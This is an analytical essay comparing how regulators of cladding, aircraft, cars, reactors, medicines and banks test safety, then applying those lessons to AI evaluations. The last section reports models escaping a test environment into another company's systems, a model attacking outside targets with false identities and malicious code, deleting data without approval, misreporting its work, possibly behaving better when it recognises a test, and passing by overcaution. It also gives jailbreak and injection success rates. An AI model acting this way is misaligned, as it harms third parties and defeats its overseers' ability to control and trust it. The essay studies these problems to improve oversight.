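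The government went further anyway, and from 21 December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new buildings over 18 metres tall that contained flats, hospitals, care homes, student accommodation or boarding-school dormitories. Desktop studies can no longer be used to approve the outer walls of these buildings. In 2022 the government extended the ban to tall hotels and hostels.

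The UK government's *Final Impact Assessment* makes clear that the ban ruled out BS 8414 tests as well as desktop studies for the buildings it covers. The government chose to control the wall's ingredients instead, partly because an inspector can check a list of materials more easily than a claim about performance. The drawback is that a wall with some combustible material is illegal on these buildings even if it would pass a properly run test. Such a rule also depends on knowing which ingredients are dangerous, which is easier for a wall containing plastic foam than for an AI model.

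Elsewhere, desktop studies survived under tighter rules:

- A manufacturer must test the product if testing is feasible. If it is too large for the furnace, the manufacturer must first test a smaller version.
- Only an organisation with the necessary expertise, such as an accredited laboratory, should write the study, and it must identify the test evidence.
- The author must follow a published standard for extending test results, or general European principles if no such standard exists.

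For walls outside the ban, such as those of tall offices, the government also commissioned a stricter British standard on how far anyone may extend a BS 8414 result.

### The case for desktop studies

Most desktop studies assessed products other than cladding. The impact assessment estimates that British laboratories ran about 1,500 fire tests a year on eight groups of products, including doors, ducts, partitions and ceilings, while assessors wrote about 7,200 desktop studies. An average fire-resistance test cost £2,500 and an equivalent study £500. At those prices, replacing every study with a test would have cost about £14 million more a year, and laboratories would have had to run almost six times as many tests.

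Some products are also too large for fire-resistance furnaces, which take specimens up to about three metres square. The UK government estimated that about 50 door and shutter products a year could not be tested, but assessors wrote about 2,500 desktop studies of doors and shutters a year, so only a small share of the studies were needed because a test was impossible. The better argument for desktop studies is that testing every minor variation would waste furnace time. If a door passes with one handle, a competent engineer can often say whether it would pass with another, and the laboratory can test a new door instead.

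Some of the surveyors, designers and engineers who answered the consultation opposed a total ban on desktop studies, arguing that industry had used them successfully for decades. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because few fire-safety products ever face a serious fire. In the summer of 2018 the government advised that desktop studies should not justify fire doors made of glass-reinforced plastic, since the standards called for tests. The industry withdrew the doors it could not show had met the standard only after the government asked for test results.

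The government estimated that the new rules would cost an extra £25.1 million over ten years, mostly for products other than cladding, but it did not estimate the value of the benefits. A total ban on desktop studies would have forced companies to test every variation of a product or stop making the untested ones. Of the 187 respondents who answered the question about a ban, 126 opposed it. A desktop study is easiest to defend when the untested product differs from a tested one in a single respect that engineers understand, and when a reader can look up the original test.

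### Safety cases for occupied towers

The same disaster led Parliament to require safety cases for buildings that people already live in. The rules apply to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, as the law firm Wedlake Bell explains, those responsible for such a building must assess its safety risks and report on what they are doing about them. When the Building Safety Regulator asks, they must apply for a building assessment certificate. The safety cases deal with fire and structural failure, as the journalist Peter Apps explains in *What is going on with Building Assessment Certificates?*

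The regulator has refused most applications for building assessment certificates. By 2 July 2025 it had completed 170 assessments and refused certificates to 125 buildings, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*. The proportion was only a little lower a year later, when Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused* reported that 66% of applications had failed so far in 2026. Assessments were also taking twice as long as the regulator had first expected.

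The refusals show that the regulator does not approve safety cases automatically, but it is harder to tell how many of the refused buildings are dangerous. The regulator said that owners often concentrated on showing that they had followed a process, when they needed to show that they were managing the risks of fire and collapse. A sound building can be refused because its case is badly written. An unsound building might also pass on a well-written case, and the refusal figures would not reveal it. The regulator also promised simpler assessment criteria to make expectations clearer to applicants and its own assessors, which suggests that both had found the standard unclear.

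A refusal also has a different effect from a failed test before sale, because people already live in the building. The owner usually gets a list of improvements to make before reassessment. Residents, often volunteers, manage more than 2,000 of the tall buildings, and the regulator acknowledged that these managers' difficulties with the process had added to residents' costs.

In July 2026 the regulator announced an approach that Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026) describes as more proportionate and targeted. It will call in new applications only when necessary while it improves the process, give volunteers more time and consider a fast track for buildings it has already refused. The government had asked the regulator to be more proportionate while keeping the highest safety standards when it made it a separate public body in January,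 according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Building Safety* (2026). If the refusal rate now falls, it will be difficult to know whether owners have made their buildings safer, learned to write better cases or met a more lenient assessor. A fixed pass mark would at least make more lenient assessment easier to detect.

### Reforming the laboratories

The ban applied to the walls of some tall buildings, but the weaknesses in testing that Celotex exploited affect all kinds of products. MHCLG estimates that existing regulations cover only about 37% of the British market for construction products. After consulting on reform in 2025, it published its plans in February 2026. Under these plans, every British body that tests or certifies construction products would need a licence from the national regulator, which could suspend or withdraw it. These bodies would also have to act in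 the public interest and manage their conflicts of interest.

Manufacturers seeking a certificate under an independent scheme would also have to disclose what tests they had done and anything that might affect the certificate's validity. Under such a rule, Celotex could not lawfully have shown a certifier the pass in May without disclosing the failure in February. The rule would be just as useful for any product that a company can test repeatedly in private, including an AI model.

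The Inquiry had recommended a bigger change, in which a public regulator would assess products and issue certificates itself, so that laboratories would no longer need to please manufacturers. The ministry accepted this only in principle. Private bodies would continue to do most of the work, which some housing associations and community groups opposed. The ministry plans to build public testing capacity and to let the regulator insist on assessing a product before it goes on sale if there are specific safety concerns, though it expects the regulator to use this power rarely.

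None of these plans was in force by late 2026. On 23 November, Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) reported that the government was still considering responses to its proposals and that construction products had no single regulator. A separate rule would require manufacturers to assess the safety risks of products that existing standards do not cover. MHCLG aimed to introduce it by the end of 2026 and bring it into force in late 2027, ten years after the fire.

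## When do other regulators insist on a test, and when do they accept analysis?

American aviation rules let a manufacturer predict the result of a safety test instead of running it. Desktop studies let English builders do the same for cladding, but on looser terms before 2018 than those in American aviation. Regulators of cars, nuclear power, medicines and banks have chosen differently. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can stage the dangerous event and how far the regulator can trust the company doing the calculations.

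### Emptying an airliner in 90 seconds

To get an airliner with more than 44 seats approved in the United States, a manufacturer must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds. People who survive a crash may have very little time to escape the fire. *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that the rule grew out of a test for airlines. From 1965 airlines had to empty a full aircraft in two minutes through half its exits, to show that their crews could carry out the emergency procedures. In 1967 the FAA made manufacturers run a test too and cut the limit to 90 seconds for both.

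The evacuation test takes place in near-darkness. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25* allows no more than 0.3 foot-candles of light outside the aircraft, roughly the light half an hour after sunset. Only one exit of each pair works, and neither passengers nor crew know which until they try. Bags, pillows and blankets litter the aisles. The test starts when the normal cabin lights go out and ends when the last person is on the ground.

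Much of the FAA's guidance is meant to stop the manufacturer from preparing too well. The manufacturer should bring more crew than it needs so that the FAA can choose who takes part, and it may not train them for the particular conditions of the test. Its employees can't sit next to an exit. The FAA approves the cabin layout in advance, in enough detail for an inspector to check the real cabin against it, which is the check the BRE failed to make on Celotex's wall. If helpers on the ground speed up the evacuation, the FAA can add seconds to the result. A manufacturer that fails must find the cause, correct it and recruit a new set of volunteers before trying again, whereas a builder whose house was leaking could seal the gaps while the fan was still running.

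The result can also limit how many seats the aircraft may have. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer asks for approval for 440 passengers, but only 420 are out after 90 seconds. The aircraft fails the test, but the FAA may still approve it for up to 420, depending on why the other 20 did not get out in time.

Airbus ran an evacuation trial of its double-deck A380 in Hamburg in March 2006. The 853 passengers and 20 crew got out in 78 seconds, and European and American regulators accepted 853 as the aircraft's passenger limit, according to *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006). CBS News' *Jumbo Jet Evacuation Drill Injures 33* reported that one man broke his leg and 32 other people had minor injuries.

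The test was harder than real life in some ways and easier in others. Kieran Daly, who took part, wrote that no airline planned to carry anything like 853 people and that 450 to 550 was more typical. But the volunteers were Airbus staff and members of local gyms, who were probably fitter than the average planeload, even though 35% had to be over 50. The crew came from a pool of 42 Lufthansa staff chosen to represent an average cabin crew, and an Airbus training manager quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that their assertiveness had greatly affected the speed of the evacuation. A pass therefore depends on the volunteers and crew as well as the aircraft.

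### When analysis can replace the evacuation

At first the FAA let manufacturers use analysis only for small changes, such as adding up to 5% more seats to an aircraft that had already passed the evacuation demonstration. In the 1970s it proposed a wider exemption that would have allowed analysis alone. The final rule, in force since December 1978, dropped that option because the FAA wanted every approval to rest on enough test data. The current rule, *14 CFR 25.803*, requires the manufacturer to run the full demonstration unless the FAA finds that "a combination of analysis and testing will provide data equivalent" to what the demonstration would produce.

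The analysis breaks the evacuation into parts that someone has already timed. Suppose earlier tests showed that a certain door and slide take 10 seconds to get ready and then let out one person a second. Up to 80 people could use that exit in 90 seconds if the aisle leading to it doesn't delay them. For each part, the manufacturer must cite a test of an identical or very similar one, and run new tests on anything unfamiliar. It should make conservative assumptions. If it leaves out a relevant test, it must record why, and the FAA must agree.

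These conditions address most of the complaints about desktop studies of cladding. It is also easier to predict how people queuing for a door will affect one another than how cladding will burn, because earlier trials have recorded the queuing many times, while a new combination of panel and insulation may burn in a way that nobody has seen.

The FAA wants fewer full evacuation trials because people get hurt in them, so analysis is attractive even when it is less convincing than a trial. But the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* points out that any fault in the original test carries over to each later aircraft approved by analysis. For example, if gym members in the test leave faster than ordinary passengers would, every calculation based on their times will be too optimistic.

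### Firing birds at engines

The bird-strike test is less realistic than the evacuation trial, which uses people leaving an aircraft. A manufacturer bolts a new engine to an outdoor stand, runs it at full climbing power and fires dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the rules at the time, which required a single four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), then eight birds of a pound and a half each, then sixteen of three ounces each.

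With the large bird, the engine fails if it disintegrates, catches fire, won't shut down or throws pieces of blade through its casing. After the smaller birds, it must also keep running for five minutes without losing more than a quarter of its power. Even with these criteria, the FAA has to judge whether each shot was fair. It may pass an engine that seems to have failed if two birds hit the same blade, which it considers unrepresentative, or fail one that seems to have passed if the birds missed the right spot.

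Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers establish that machines are safe, found disputes about nearly every detail:

- The rules fix the weight of the birds but not the species, and a dense, bony cormorant may do more damage than a softer bird of equal weight.
- Sixteen small birds stand for a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas.
- The cannon fires at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots or more at heights where they meet birds. The FAA replied that the slower speed puts more stress on the blades. The pilots' union called that an unproven assumption.

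The FAA has changed its bird-ingestion test in response to new evidence. According to AIN's *Bird-ingestion Test Requirements Amended* (2007), it wrote new rules in 2000, soon considered them insufficient, and tightened them for large engines in 2007, partly because bird patterns near airports had changed. The stricter test applied only to new designs. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and its pilots landed it on the Hudson River. Downer thinks no efficient engine could withstand a flock of large geese, so the test could not have removed that danger.

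A general problem underlies these disputes. Downer (2019) argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that an unlimited number of things might matter in use, while a tester can reproduce only some of them and has to rely on theory to choose which. The argument is sound. It is a reason to compare test results with what happens later, but not to prefer analysis, because a model also leaves things out.

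Airlines can make that comparison on a very large scale. The FAA asks for critical systems that fail less than once in a billion hours of flight, and a single system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show this directly. Manufacturers instead test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. Most airliners have proved about as reliable as predicted. Downer (2017) finds this puzzling in *The Aviation Paradox*, given how doubtful the tests and models are.

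Downer's explanation is that each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones with millions of flights behind them. Manufacturers change little at a time, often wait until military aircraft have used a new technology for decades, and investigate every crash. The De Havilland Comet passed its pressure tests in the 1950s and then broke up in flight because of cracks at the corners of its windows. Engineers learned from the wreckage, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

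Concorde differed from earlier designs much more than ordinary airliners do. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, which Downer estimates made the aircraft an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is too little evidence to establish an exact rate, but it fits the explanation and suggests that a certification test is most trustworthy for a product much like its predecessors.

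### Cars that recognised the test

Car regulators have long measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory. A driver follows a set schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers and instruments analyse the exhaust. Because the schedule is fixed, cars can be compared with one another, but manufacturers also know exactly what the car will have to do.

Volkswagen took advantage of this. It wrote engine software that recognised the laboratory schedule from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars could emit up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and form smog. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law. The Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen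 in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit.

Unlike Celotex, which sent the laboratory a different wall from the one it sold, Volkswagen submitted the same cars, with the same software, that its customers bought. An inspector comparing the two would have found no difference. Volkswagen cheated by making the cars behave differently during tests. After the scandal, the American regulator announced that it would add tests whose conditions manufacturers could not predict. An AI model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use could also behave differently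 when tested, even if nobody designed it to.

Outright cheating explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, examined 15 new European diesels and found that their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road averaged about seven times the legal limit. The group also estimated that the gap between official and real carbon dioxide figures in Europe grew from about 8% in 2001 to around 40% in the mid-2010s. Manufacturers could legally lower their official figures a good deal, for instance by choosing favourable tyres and preparing the test car carefully.

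Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes while portable instruments measure its emissions. At first a diesel could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. From January 2020 the multiple for new types fell to 1.5, or 120 milligrams. The allowance exists because portable instruments are less precise, though the first figure was also a concession to manufacturers. Diesels approved under the road test have been much cleaner in use than earlier ones, so regulators got a better result by accepting a less precise measurement of more realistic driving.

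Official fuel figures still come from laboratory tests, which Europe made more demanding in 2017. In 2024 the European Commission compared the official figures with readings from meters inside cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol or on a battery charged from the mains, emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because drivers charged them less often than the calculation assumed. Even if the laboratory measured each hybrid correctly in both modes, the result was misleading because it also depended on a guess about how people would use the car.

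### Why nobody tests a full reactor accident

If a laboratory test of a car is unrealistic, the regulator can test the car on the road. Engineers can test a nuclear power station's pumps, valves and generators, and they have melted fuel in small research reactors, but no regulator would let an operator cause a meltdown at a full-sized plant to test its defences.

Operators therefore use probabilistic safety analysis, which combines evidence about the parts into an estimate for the whole plant. Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They list the systems that should respond and estimate how likely each is to fail. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in damage to the reactor core and add the results.

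An invented example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that the plant loses all power in a given year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The probability is then roughly 0.01 × (0.0001 + 0.001), or 11 in a million. An analysis that assumed independence would give a figure eleven times too low, even if tests had measured each generator's failure rate perfectly.

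Something similar happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's flood defences. The safety assessments had wrongly treated the backup generators as independent of one another. The defences worked as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest earthquake, and so the largest tsunami, that could strike. Downer explains that the regulator's models could not expose this mistake because they used the same assumption about earthquakes. He thinks the best seismology available when the plant was designed supported the assumption, but acknowledges the argument that by 2011 the science no longer did. If that argument is right, the operator could have seen the danger before the accident.

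Experience corrects such mistakes much more slowly with reactors than in aviation. Before Fukushima, the world had about 400 working reactors of many designs, and operators adapted even similar ones to local conditions. Downer calculates in *The Aviation Paradox* that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, the record would still have been about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. But the record can show that the estimates were too optimistic. Downer cites historical rates of one serious meltdown for every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, well above official predictions. At one in 3,000, 400 reactors would have a meltdown every seven or eight years on average.

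The industry replies that past accidents involved older or different designs. Downer answers that if accidents at other plants don't count as evidence, neither do the years those plants ran safely. Satisfying both sides is difficult because a new design has no record of its own.

Probabilistic analysis is still useful because it can show, for example, that one valve contributes more to the risk than everything else together. An engineer can act on that even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. The analysis becomes a problem when a regulator treats that estimate as a measurement. Downer describes how an American study in 1957 examined what a major accident would do, while another in 1975 concluded that such accidents were too improbable to merit that attention. Evacuation planning then focused on small leaks. A regulator that doubted the estimate would instead put reactors further apart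 and prepare for a large release of radioactivity. The same objection applies to British nuclear safety cases wherever they rely on a low probability instead of preparing for failure.

### Why medicines still need trials on people

Medicines regulators can require tests of the finished product in the people it is meant for, at some risk to them. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show in well-controlled trials that a new drug works. Companies usually begin with a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, continue with a few hundred patients and finish with one or more large trials. In the large trials, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, and ideally neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving which. Researchers fix the main outcome and the statistical threshold beforehand. A trial therefore has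 most of the parts of a measured test, although the regulator weighs the results case by case.

Drug regulators insist on human trials because predictions about the human body are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though they looked promising in the laboratory and in animals.

Doctors' reasoning can fail just as badly. In the 1980s they gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, which doctors could measure quickly and accurately, but two of the drugs also increased deaths. When American researchers later ran a large trial with deaths as the outcome, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos.

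Harmful drugs can also pass trials. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999 on the basis of trials. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because a longer trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A trial of a few thousand people can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval and can restrict a drug or remove it from sale.

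By 2026 regulators had begun to accept simulation for narrower questions. Companies use models of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs to predict whether two medicines will interact, and the FDA sometimes accepts the prediction in place of a separate trial. In 2008 it accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. A 2022 law removed the general requirement for animal tests and listed computer models among the alternatives. In 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, partly by using computer models of toxicity.

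Most of these models replace animal tests or small supporting studies, and researchers can check them against measurements from many earlier patients. Regulators rarely use them to decide whether a new drug works. The main exception to requiring human trials of effectiveness exists for ethical reasons, not because models have improved. Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to anthrax, so since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve treatments for such threats based on animal studies and safety data from people. It accepts weaker evidence there because otherwise there would be no approved treatment.

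### Banks that estimated their own risks

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the loss when a borrower doesn't repay. The older rules set a fixed requirement for each broad category of loan, so a bank needed as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one in the same category. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany implemented in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

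The supervisor had to approve each model first. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters, so supervisors had a lot to check.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default in the next year. German supervisors approved the banks' models for one group of loans at a time, so for some years a firm could have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined the capital it had to hold against the loan, and another from a bank whose estimate did not. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

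For a typical loan, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculated that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for all the loans covered by the new models if the rules had used actual default rates. The understatement was greatest where banks gained most from it, for example at banks that were short of capital. These banks had some awareness of the risk, judging by the interest rates they charged on those loans, which were similar to or higher than the rates on loans outside the new system.

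When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates for loans already on their books. A supervisor who looked only for altered figures might have found nothing wrong. The errors were concentrated in loans made after the reform, as if the models had stopped working once money depended on them. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which also fits the airtightness results.

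The study covers one country up to 2012, a period that includes a financial crisis, and Behn and colleagues don't settle whether the reform's benefits outweighed its harm. But comparing estimates for the same firm in the same year rules out many innocent explanations. Researchers could check the estimates only because some borrowers default every year. They have far less evidence for checking a reactor operator's estimate of the chance of a meltdown, and would have far less for checking an AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

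Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. In December 2017, the Basel Committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* set out the final version of Basel III, which included an output floor. The floor prevents a bank's models from reducing its requirement below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method, as *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* explains. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's models give €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million in capital.

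The standard method is also a model, and a crude one, but the bank can't adjust it. The floor may also require a bank with very safe loans to hold more capital than it needs. Banks got nine years to phase the floor in, according to Euromoney's *Bankers welcome final Basel III rules through gritted teeth*. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in about 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by October 2025. The United States has proposed exempting trading risks that banks may still model themselves, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

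In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) go further and favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without estimating risk. That ratio is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, the fault Basel II was supposed to correct.

### Conditions for a pass-or-fail test

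A pass-or-fail test has worked best where five conditions hold. No sector fully meets all five, but aviation comes close. An evacuation lasts a minute or two and anyone can time it, an airline can't rearrange the cabin much without new evidence, and aircraft of one type are nearly identical. A false pass could kill everyone on board one aircraft, but the authorities can then ground the rest, as they did with Concorde for more than a year.

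Some of these conditions matter more than others. If units differ, as new homes do, a regulator can have every one tested. If a product behaves differently under test, more of the same testing won't help, and the regulator has to measure the product in use. The hardest case is an event that nobody can reproduce and that would be too harmful to allow even once. The regulator then has to rely on analysis, and should prepare for the analysis to be wrong.

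| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails | What regulators do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity can be measured directly | Seconds to empty an aircraft | Probability of a meltdown | Test the parts and calculate the rest |
| The event can be reproduced | A bird entering an engine | A full reactor accident | Rely on analysis and plan for failure |
| The product stays as tested | An approved aircraft cabin | Volkswagen's diesels on the road | Measure the product in use |
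| Units are alike | Airliners of one type | New homes | Test every unit |
| A false pass is survivable | A draughty home, or a car the maker can recall | A large reactor or a major bank | Require safety margins, such as extra capital |

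## What could an AI system be measured for, and where would the pass mark come from?

A pass-or-fail test needs a measurable quantity, such as air leakage or the time it takes to evacuate an aircraft. AI developers already run many evaluations before a release. The ones that concern severe harm measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves when given a task.

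OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has examples of all three. A system card is a developer's safety report on a model it is releasing. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The table sorts the card's evaluations by the five parts of a measured test.

| | Dangerous ability | Safeguards | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity** | Share of laboratory problems solved | Share of attacks resisted | Share of tasks in which the model oversteps its authority |
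| **Procedure** | Fixed questions written by experts | Prompts designed to get round refusals | Simulated jobs with a chance to misbehave |
| **Pass mark** | Usually a score below a strong human expert's | No figure given | No figure given |
| **Sample** | The model, with its refusals removed or allowed for | The model, mostly without the filters around it in use | The model, mostly without the filters around it in use |
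| **Consequence of failing** | Stronger safeguards before release | Better safeguards or restricted access | More training, or no release |

### Passing by failing

A developer passes an ability test when the model fails at the task, because a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon needs no safeguards against people who would ask it to. The developer can therefore pass wrongly, without anyone cheating, if the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability.

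Elicitation is the effort testers make during an evaluation to bring out the most a model can do. They can phrase the questions better, allow more attempts, give the model tools or train it further on similar tasks. If the developer decides how much of this to do, a model could pass because the testers did too little, just as any house would pass an airtightness test if the builder could set the pressure low enough.

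*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If the pass mark had been a limit of 10%, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second.

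Barnett and Thiergart conclude that ability tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation, and nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers need only get more out of the model than an attacker could. Testers may have an advantage, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but they lose much of it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The exception does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found.

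Developers have since adopted much of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It calls for the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest danger level, for computer attacks. This puts the burden of proof on whoever believes that the model lacks the ability, as an inverted test requires.

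OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had positive evidence within a month. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so the company built a second test from 20 newer ones. In sessions led by experts, the model also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. That success is stronger evidence that the model has this ability than a low score would have been that it lacks it.

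Developers still rely on low scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the point about lower bounds but also counts on some evaluations to help "rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. Both can be true if the test is much easier than the dangerous task and the testers tried hard. A model that can't correct a routine laboratory procedure, even with good tools and many attempts, is unlikely to guide a beginner through a much harder one. Barnett and Thiergart go a little too far in denying that failure on a test can be strong evidence of inability. The strength of the evidence depends on how much easier the test is and how hard the testers tried, so a regulator would have to write the required effort into the test procedure.

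Refusals can produce a false pass too. In one biology test of 60 questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, or at all. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting every such response as correct, which added 16 correct answers and raised the score to 90%, above the threshold.

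### Testing the safeguards

In a test of safeguards, the developer wants the model to succeed. The testers' effort matters just as much here, because a weak attack gives a false pass, just as weak elicitation does.

The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks for computer attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, so the model could stop fewer than 91.5% of attackers. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who finds a method that works can keep using it.

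Some evaluations measure how often attacks succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests on the model alone. When the model is in use, separate programs also screen requests and answers, so customers use a better-protected system than the one in those tests. A regulator would have to specify which of the two to test.

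A pass mark for safeguards is also hard to find. The *Preparedness Framework* requires one for each safeguard, but the system card only compares the jailbreak results with those of earlier models and gives no minimum. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the policy's safeguards sections don't state a level of assurance, which makes the policy a weak commitment. Comparing models can show improvement, but the previous model may have been far from safe enough.

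### Testing behaviour

Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI gave its models simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the models had a policy on when to ask the user for approval, as they normally do for customers, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

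Another kind of behaviour test, a honeypot, offers the model a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* recounts. That gave OpenAI a particular reason to use a honeypot, so it took the hardest problems from the security test involved in the incident and planted a shortcut near each. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

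AISI, the British government's institute, got a different result from its own simulated security challenges. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, GPT-6 Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions included inventing false identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The same model went out of bounds 0% of the time on one test and 12% on another, and a regulator who chose the first test would have passed it.

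The contrast supports another of Barnett and Thiergart's arguments, that a honeypot can expose bad behaviour but cannot establish good behaviour. OpenAI accepts the same limit on its own zero. (A model may also recognize the test and behave better because of it.)

Barnett and Thiergart also wrote that researchers lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring a model's underlying tendencies. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious overreach, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. These results measure how often each model overreached in something close to real work, although they depend on how the monitor classified each case, and OpenAI warns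 that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

A model can also pass a behaviour test by doing very little. If it gives up at every obstacle, it will never exceed its authority, but nobody will want to use it. A regulator would need to measure usefulness as well, or developers could pass by making their models overly cautious.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI ran into this trade-off with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would not release the model, which it had planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at not giving up, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users.

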